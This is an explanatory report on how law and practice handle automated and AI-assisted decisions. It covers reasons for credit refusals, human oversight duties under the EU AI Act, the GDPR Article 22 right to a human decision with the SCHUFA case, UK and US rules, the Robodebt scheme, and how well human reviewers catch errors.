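The interpretation accepts several methods of choosing the reasons. One picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who narrowly passed, and another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Both rely on each factor having its own score, as on a scorecard. A boosted-tree model doesn't have separate scores, so the lender first has to calculate how much each factor contributed to the result. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for this, and the bank applied for a patent. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law favours comparing the applicant with people close to the cut-off, whereas the Wells Fargo illustration used a much stronger profile for comparison. They find no rule in the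 law on how to divide an effect that several factors produce together.

The duty still applies in 2026, but the federal guidance on applying it to AI is no longer in force. The CFPB withdrew two relevant circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In the first, from 2022, it had confirmed that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. In the second, it had concluded that lenders using AI could not tick a reason on its sample form if that reason didn't accurately describe the decision (CFPB, 2023).

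Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a further rule change, which took effect on 21 July 2026. The new rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more than others, but kept the notice requirements. The official interpretation still requires accurate reasons, so a lender that ticks a reason its model never used would be in breach even without the circulars.

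### Do explanations give false comfort?

Critics argue that explanations can reassure people without telling them anything reliable. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects an application from a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and advises her to increase it to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. The bank's explanation would be a correct counterfactual but would still mislead her, because her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. With a complex model, both assumptions may be wrong, and she can't tell from the bank's letter.

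Lenders also have an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to dispute when several are valid. An applicant who receives a tidy list of reasons may give up a complaint that would have succeeded.

The main reply is that an explanation gives people grounds to contest a decision, even if it describes the model imperfectly. A loan applicant who learns that late payments counted against her can show that she paid on time. A list of reasons may also expose a factor that the lender shouldn't have used. For this reason, the US Congress expected that requiring lenders to explain their decisions would discourage discrimination, although it can only do so if lenders give their real reasons.

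The reply is strongest for errors in the data, but a person may not need an explanation of the model to find them. In the Austrian case, the CJEU noted that a separate part of Article 15 already lets people check whether their personal data are correct. The reply is weaker for errors in the model, because an applicant can't show that a contribution of 1.4 points for moving house is too high without data on thousands of other borrowers, which only the lender or an authority is likely to have.

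Günther and colleagues propose stating an explanation's limits in the explanation itself. In their sample card, for a simple model trained on old German credit data, they advise an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. They add that this will work only if she doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants might change the result. Stating these limits makes the advice somewhat less falsely reassuring, and the odd condition about the checking account gives the applicant or a regulator something specific to challenge.

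## Designing a system so that a person can oversee it

An explanation usually comes after a decision, when a patient may already have waited too long or a job may have gone to someone else. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can watch them and step in during use, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to do this. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk.

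### What the provider has to build

Article 14, in the text from Osborne Clarke, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has applied the other requirements. A provider therefore can't use oversight to excuse poor data or inadequate testing.

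The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some into the system where technically feasible, such as a stop button, and may identify others for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a second nurse checks certain patients. Under Recital 73, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the measures should also, where appropriate, include "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". For example, an insulin pump could have a maximum dose set in written code that applies whatever its learned model calculates.

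Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do. Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a learned model to assign each patient one of five levels of urgency, based on age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure.

| The overseer must be able to | In the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The nurse knows that the provider tested the model on few patients over 80, and can see when a sensor stops sending data |
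| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Training includes real cases that the model ranked wrongly |
| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse knows that level 3 means "can wait up to an hour" |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The nurse can move a patient to level 2 without asking permission |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | One button ends the automatic ranking and prints the current list |

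The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and no article requires proof that overseers catch any particular share of errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that a requirement like this is hard to assess with traditional compliance tests. An assessor can press a stop button to confirm that it works, but finding out whether a tired nurse on a night shift would press it takes an experiment with nurses. The paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in automated decisions, in less specific terms.

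The AI Act refers to automation bias, a psychological concept that is unusual in a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility for reducing it as asymmetric. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but a hospital that uses the system, not the provider, controls shifts, staffing and workload. Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Awareness is also a modest goal, since people can know about the bias and still follow bad advice.

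### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is important. If each checker accepts one false match in ten, and they work independently, both will accept only one in a hundred. If the second checker can see the first one's answer, or if the same resemblance misleads them both, the combined figure could be close to one in ten, so the second check would add almost nothing.

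The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is wide because these are the areas where authorities have most reason to search for faces. Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded footage still may not base a decision that harms someone legally solely on the system's output.

### What the deployer has to do

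Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A nurse who needs a manager's approval for each override doesn't have the necessary authority. Support presumably includes time. A recruiter who has to check 400 CVs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read one. Article 26(3) lets the hospital decide how to organise its staff to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.

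The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. To make suspension realistic, the hospital needs staff who can still rank patients without the system. Routine monitoring is easier for banks, which meet that duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

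Article 27 requires some deployers to describe their oversight arrangements in advance. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, including how they will carry out the oversight measures. They must send the results to the authority, which can then see a public hospital's oversight plan, for example, before anything has gone wrong. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from 16 November 2026, invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

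Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy for providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require them to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. The Digital Omnibus reduced this to measures that "support the development" of literacy and made explicit that they don't have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. According to recital 8, the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations.

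The Omnibus didn't change Article 26, which requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the softening of Article 4 matters less for those systems than it seems to. But the Article 26 requirement doesn't apply to uses like patient triage until 2 December 2027. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the AI Act's only general training duty for the nurses in the example.

### From legal duty to engineering

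A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to turn Article 14 into something engineers can design and check. DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026 and listed the public enquiry as open until 7 October. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, an earlier plan covered oversight, logging and transparency in one standard. Because prEN 18229-3 is a draft, it can still change and does not give anyone a presumption of conformity. According to DIN's summary, it is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

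DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but publishes the table of contents free of charge. The headings reveal which subjects the drafters cover, though not what they require:

| Area | Subjects in the headings |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk scenarios, reaction timeframe, selection of measures, technical infeasibility of real-time intervention, overload and conflict |
| Kinds of measure | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring |
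| Measures left to the deployer | Conditions, limitations on residual risk, notifications |
| People | Awareness of automation bias, testing for it, interpretation of outputs, training material |
| Ways to intervene | Disregard, override, reverse, transition to a safe state |
| Remote biometric identification | Technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, reviewer independence, reviewer competency |

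Two of these subjects have no direct counterpart in Article 14. DIN's contents list for the draft includes reaction time, which the article never mentions. The draft also has a heading on testing for automation bias, whereas the article requires only that overseers remain aware of it.

A parallel international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, gives guidance on human oversight. Its public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

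### Thirty minutes in an emergency department

The three kinds of measure differ mainly in when a person looks at the output, so the choice depends on how quickly an error causes harm. One risk scenario is that the triage model places a patient with internal bleeding at level 3, with a wait of up to an hour, instead of level 2. If the provider's medical advisers conclude that treatment has to start within 30 minutes of the ranking, someone has to notice the error, reach the patient, correct the ranking and begin treatment in that time.

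Retrospective review is too slow for this patient. A senior doctor who goes through last week's rankings will discover the mistake days later.

Continuous monitoring, with a nurse checking every ranking as it appeared, would be fast enough. But at three minutes per patient and twelve arrivals an hour, the checks would take 36 minutes of every hour. On a bad night with 25 arrivals an hour, they would take 75 minutes, so one nurse couldn't keep up when the department was busiest and mistakes were most dangerous.

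The provider could therefore choose alert-triggered intervention. A sensor on the patient's arm measures pulse and blood pressure again after ten minutes, and a simple written rule raises an alert if either has passed a fixed limit, whatever the model's ranking. In the slowest case that the design allows, the sequence would be:

| Minutes after the ranking | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model places the patient at level 3 |
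| 10 | The sensor takes new readings and the rule alerts a nurse |
| 15 | The nurse has not answered, so the alert goes to a doctor |
| 20 | The doctor reaches the patient |
| 23 | The doctor finishes the check and changes the level to 2 |
| 28 | Treatment starts |

This leaves two minutes to spare. The new readings are essential because the model has already interpreted the old ones incorrectly. An alert that depended on low model confidence would miss any error the model made with high confidence.

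The alerts also have drawbacks. Suppose the model ranks 20 out of 1,000 patients too low, and the rule raises 125 alerts and catches 16 of those 20. Then 109 of the alerts (87%) are false alarms, and staff may learn to ignore them. The rule also misses four patients, so the hospital needs a retrospective review to look for a pattern among them. If all four were over 80, the provider could lower the alert limits for that age group.

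Following the division in Article 14(3), the provider builds the rule, the alert and the controls into the product, while the hospital fits the sensors and makes sure that a nurse and a doctor are on call. The provider has to describe the hospital's tasks in the instructions for use.

Staff also need ways to disregard, override and reverse a ranking, and to stop the system safely. A nurse disregards the ranking by ignoring it for one patient, and overrides it by entering another level, which the software must not change back when it next updates the list. Reversing a ranking means undoing its effects, for example by calling back a patient whom staff have sent to a distant waiting room. To stop in a safe state, the system should clear the screen and tell staff to rank patients by hand, because a frozen list would look normal while new arrivals failed to appear on it.

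People overseeing a CV sorter have much more time to act. If a company takes three weeks to fill a job, a recruiter who rereads a sample of rejected CVs every Friday can still invite a good applicant to an interview. Reviewing decisions afterwards may be enough for a CV sorter, although it would be useless for the bleeding patient.

### Testing the overseers

The most practical official advice so far comes from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI. Its guide to human oversight was developed from a pilot in which companies tried the AI Act's requirements. The guide is not binding, predates the Omnibus, and is due for an update.

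AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its example of a smart insulin pump, the system suggests an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. It should work only in a test environment, because a planted error during treatment could lead to a real mistake.

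The hospital could try this with 200 invented patients, 20 of them ranked wrongly on purpose. If the nurses caught 14 of the errors, the detection rate would be 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The test would probably also overstate how many errors the nurses usually catch, because they know it is an exercise and one ranking in ten is wrong, compared with one in fifty on a normal day in the earlier example. A poor score would still be a clear warning, and an assessor would learn more from the test than from a slide about automation bias in the training material.

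AESIA also wants a record of what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. If the two almost always agree, either the system is very good or the overseer has stopped checking. The log would look the same in both cases, but a forced-error test can show which is true.

### Approval before or correction afterwards

AESIA distinguishes three roles for people. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action later. Every system needs a "human in command", who takes ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions. The deployer chooses between approval and later correction, and the provider supplies the technical means. AESIA also wants a way to switch the system off immediately, and refers to a continuity plan for restoring the work that the system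 supported.

For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends that a person approve actions in advance, even when there are many, because later correction may not undo harm to a person's rights. This suits its example of a program that proposes welfare payments, where an official can examine each family's case and nobody needs an answer within seconds. It also suits the insulin pump AESIA describes, where a doctor confirms the next dose before the patient refills the device.

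Many modern insulin pumps adjust the flow of insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A doctor who had to approve every adjustment for 50 patients would make 14,400 decisions a day, one every six seconds around the clock. Some vehicles and weapons leave even less time for approval.

The draft standard addresses this problem in a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which shows that its drafters expect some systems to act too fast for a person to step in. The heading doesn't show which substitutes a provider may use, and the clause could change in response to comments. The AI Act leaves some room for such systems, since it requires built-in measures only where they are technically feasible and requires that overseers be given the abilities it lists only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. AESIA adds that the less oversight people can exercise,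 the more demanding the other checks and governance should be.

For the fast pump, a doctor could set a maximum dose in advance, the pump could sound an alarm when blood sugar falls, and the doctor could review the record every week. No person would then oversee individual doses, but the doctor's choice of maximum would still protect the patient against a massive overdose. It would not protect against doses that are slightly wrong all day but stay within the limit, so evidence that the pump avoids those errors has to come from testing.

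Providers may also be tempted to call intervention infeasible when it is merely inconvenient. A CV sorter rejects an applicant in milliseconds, but the employer can wait two days before sending the rejection, which gives a recruiter time to intervene. An authority should therefore ask whether the task requires that speed or whether it is a design choice.

### What a person adds to each kind of software

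An overseer of the 40% debt rule is useful for checking its inputs. The rule already does exactly what its author wrote, so repeating the division adds little. If a clerk enters a monthly income of €2,500 in the field for yearly income, an applicant with €5,000 of debt appears to have a ratio of 200% instead of 16.7%, and is refused. Anyone who sees 200% should be suspicious, and can find the mistake by checking a payslip. The bank can then search for every other file with the same mistake.

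An overseer can also notice that a correct result is unjust. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and owes €12,500, but an employer has agreed to repay €3,000 of the debt next month. The applicant fails the 40% rule because the debt is 41.7% of income, although it will soon be 31.7%. A loan officer can make an exception and suggest a better rule. The AI Act probably doesn't cover the 40% rule, but data protection law may give the applicant a right to contest the refusal.

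Learned systems can also suffer from wrong inputs and unjust results, and they add errors with no visible cause. The triage model may rank a patient too low even when every input and every line of code is correct. The nurse can't find the mistake by inspecting the program, and has to notice that the ranking doesn't fit the patient, who is pale and sweating. This works because the nurse has information that the model lacks. A recruiter who sees only the same CV as the software is much less able to notice a mistake.

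A weak overseer can make the results worse. Suppose a CV sorter misjudges 50 of 1,000 applicants. If a recruiter corrects 30 of these errors but also overturns 38 of the 950 correct decisions, the total rises to 58 errors. To reduce the total, the recruiter would have to overturn fewer than 30 correct decisions, or about 3% of them. This total counts all errors equally, but errors often differ in seriousness. In triage, an unnecessary check takes a few minutes, while missing a haemorrhage may kill the patient, so a nurse who overrides the system too often may still do more good than harm.

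Overseers of learned systems therefore need information about many cases as well as the one on the screen. In AESIA's welfare example, the interface shows officials how accurate earlier predictions were and whether similar families receive similar amounts. A record of overrides also helps. If it shows that nurses raise the urgency of 9% of patients over 80 but only 2% of younger ones, the provider knows which patients to add to the next round of training and testing, even though no single correction explains the difference.

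## The right to a human decision

The AI Act places oversight duties on providers and deployers, while Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone using personal data, for example to predict their health or reliability. The right applies to decisions made by hand-written rules as well as trained models, as long as the software processes personal data.

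### What Article 22 forbids and allows

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effect is significant. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the court read it as a general prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

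The right to a human decision has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

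If a lender applies the 40% debt rule automatically, with its applicants' consent, an applicant whose employer is about to repay part of their debt can ask for one of the lender's employees to review the case. The employee must consider the repayment but doesn't have to approve the loan.

### A credit score as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the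 lending decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then challenged the rejection in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which saw a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score, because it had made no decision. The lender might have to explain that logic but couldn't, because it generally knew only the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be the decision.

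On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". If a score were only a preparatory step, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another formally decide.

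A score can therefore be an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The CJEU gave no figure for "strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score clearly plays the determining role, but if it reads the files and refuses 60, the score's role is much less certain. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave (comment on Verfassungsblog, 2023), so another credit agency could argue that its customers use scores differently.

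After the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but it needed one of the exceptions to apply. The Wiesbaden court found only one possible basis, a paragraph of German data protection law, and doubted that this paragraph was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German judges. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

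### When a person's involvement counts

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add an employee who clicks "confirm". Regulators don't accept this as human involvement. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, as PPC Land reports. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives a more detailed test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

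- review the decision at a point when this can still change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO applies these criteria to each decision, so spot checks are not enough. If a manager reviews one rejection in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

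The list of criteria doesn't include time, but a reviewer with too little time can hardly meet them. When the ICO looked at recruitment, most employers told it that their tools only supported human decisions, but in *Meaningful human involvement* the ICO reports evidence that managers often made no real decision about low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

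Suppose 240 of 400 candidates are red. At five seconds each, the manager gets through them in 20 minutes. At three minutes each, it would take 12 hours, and much of the saving that justified buying the tool would disappear. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or admit that the rejections are automated, in which case the legal safeguards apply. EU employers may soon face the same choice, since the EU's data protection authorities have selected automated recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

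A review can also come too late. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers immediately lost their income from Uber. The French authority, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

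Both statements could be true if the reviews took place after the suspensions. A later review can provide the human intervention that Article 22 requires when an exception applies, but it doesn't turn the suspension into a human decision. The driver may also have lost a week's earnings before the review.

### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules on automated decisions have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions that significantly affect people. They must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data and for decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which are purposes Parliament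 has approved in advance.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. It requires only that a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an officer who could intervene but never does would satisfy it.

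Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the UK's new safeguards do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. If an official refuses a benefit claim on a program's advice, the claimant therefore can't use these safeguards to contest the refusal. Huq looks to an older rule of public law, the *Tameside* duty, which requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because its right to an explanation also covers such decisions.

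California regulates "automated decisionmaking technology" under its consumer privacy law. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must meet the duties on this technology from 1 January 2027. The definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency rejects a request to put AI back into the definition. According to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, by Bass, Berry & Sims, calculators and spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace human decisions. A landlord's spreadsheet that rejects every tenant whose rent would exceed 40% of income could therefore fall under the rules.

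Californians can opt out of automated processing for significant decisions, but a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a qualified person. The reviewer must analyse the output, know "how to interpret and use" it, and have the authority to change the decision (quoted in Lowenstein Sandler, 2025).

Colorado's AI law of 2024 never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law's duties apply when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. A Colorado employer may therefore have duties even when a manager makes the final decision, whereas a UK employer in the same position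 could be exempt from the safeguards. The remaining duties mainly concern transparency, notice, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

| Law | Test for human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Is the decision "solely" automated? A score can be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it | In force; proposal to amend it pending |
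| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Is a person meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect? | In force |
| California | Does a person understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision? | In force; duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Does the tool materially influence the decision, whoever makes it? | Due to apply from 1 January 2027, subject to the lawsuit |

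### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22, in a Digital Omnibus separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The proposal would replace the prohibition with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and make clear that they may do so even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticises the proposal as a move away from the general ban.

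The member states seem less keen on restructuring Article 22. A draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council was still revising its text in late May. By June the file was on its way to the European Parliament, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports. The present Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a change.

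### Robodebt: a simple rule without human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused enormous harm without any machine learning. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person supplied no other evidence, the scheme used income averaging, which divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

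Suppose a worker earns A$26,000 in half a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so the worker is entitled to the full A$500. Averaging the earnings over the whole year gives an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would cut the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, although the worker owes nothing.

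This rule is short, readable and predictable, but it is wrong for anyone with irregular earnings, because Australian law assessed benefits by what people earned in each fortnight. Welfare data had been matched with tax data before, but Robodebt differed in its lack of human oversight, according to Money Magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. An officer who asked the worker's employer for payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

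The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The government also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

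A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and reported on 7 July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In an extract in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commission criticises the scheme's rushed introduction and the lack of interest in whether it was legal. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. The Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal had not hindered the scheme.

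Restoring human checks would therefore have only partly fixed the problem. A reviewer ordered to accept averaged income would have approved the same debts, and senior officials ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful. The officers' checks were valuable because they brought in evidence the software didn't have.

A similar scheme in the EU would most likely fall outside the AI Act, because people wrote the whole rule. Article 22 of the GDPR could apply, although a government might pass a law authorising the decisions. The UK's position is less clear. The ICO accepts in *What is ADM?* (2026) that an automated decision doesn't need AI or a complex algorithm. But its draft guidance suggests that software may not be making a "decision" when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

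That exclusion is better read narrowly, because a broad reading would cover both income averaging and the 40% debt rule. Both rules evaluate a person's finances, unlike the rule about payment cards, and the Act has no exception for simple rules.

### How far the same duties can go

Robodebt is the clearest argument for technology-neutral duties. A person who wrongly loses an income suffers the same harm whether the cause is a neural network or a formula that averages annual income over 26 fortnights. Neutral duties also avoid disputes about whether logistic regression is AI, and they give public bodies no reason to choose a crude formula just to reduce their obligations.

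But the right is less useful to someone judged by a learned system. An officer can refute an averaged debt with payslips and a calculator, while an employee reviewing the loan model's score can check the inputs but has no comparable way to check the score itself. The ICO notes that profiling makes outcomes hard for reviewers to explain or challenge. The UK's instruction to consider profiling helps somewhat, but it isn't specific to learned systems, since a hand-written scorecard also profiles people.

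Individual review is also bad at finding patterns. In Robodebt, one test case of a person who worked for half the year would have exposed the error for everyone in that position. But a learned model's errors may be spread unevenly over thousands of people, none of whom can tell from one refusal that a group is faring badly. Many will never ask for a review. Nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, according to a survey by the Dutch authority, cited by PPC Land.

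These differences justify extra duties to test learned systems and examine their data, but they don't justify denying the right to a human decision to people refused by a simple rule. A legislature can impose those duties and also extend the right to these people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado moved from "artificial intelligence" to "automated decision-making technology" and, in the same law, dropped the duty to carry out impact assessments. Such assessments could have revealed errors that no single applicant could notice.

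## How well human overseers catch errors

A right to human review protects people only if reviewers notice wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone. Researchers usually measure this by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers find. In two experiments from 2026, one with programmers and one with radiologists, reviewers caught about 39% of the errors that came with no warning from the AI.

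### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions on loans and a reviewer can reverse any of them. The result depends on three numbers:

- *e*, the share of the system's decisions that are wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches
- *f*, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

The errors left at the end are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

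final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate (*e*) of 2%, it makes 200 errors. A reviewer who detects 40% of errors (*d*) corrects 80 and misses 120. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions (*f*), that adds 294 errors. The final total is 414 errors, or about 4.1% of decisions, which is about twice as many as the system would have made alone. Only about one in five of the reviewer's overrides is right.

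Review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The better the system, the harder this is to achieve:

| System's error rate | Highest *f* at which review helps, if *d* = 40% | If *d* = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The reviewer in the example would therefore catch more errors than they add only if the system were wrong more than 7% of the time. At its 2% error rate, the review is worthwhile only if the errors caught are, on average, at least about 3.7 times as harmful as the errors added. This is more plausible in triage than in lending.

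### Experiments with programmers and doctors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how confident they were would not have revealed most of the misses. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

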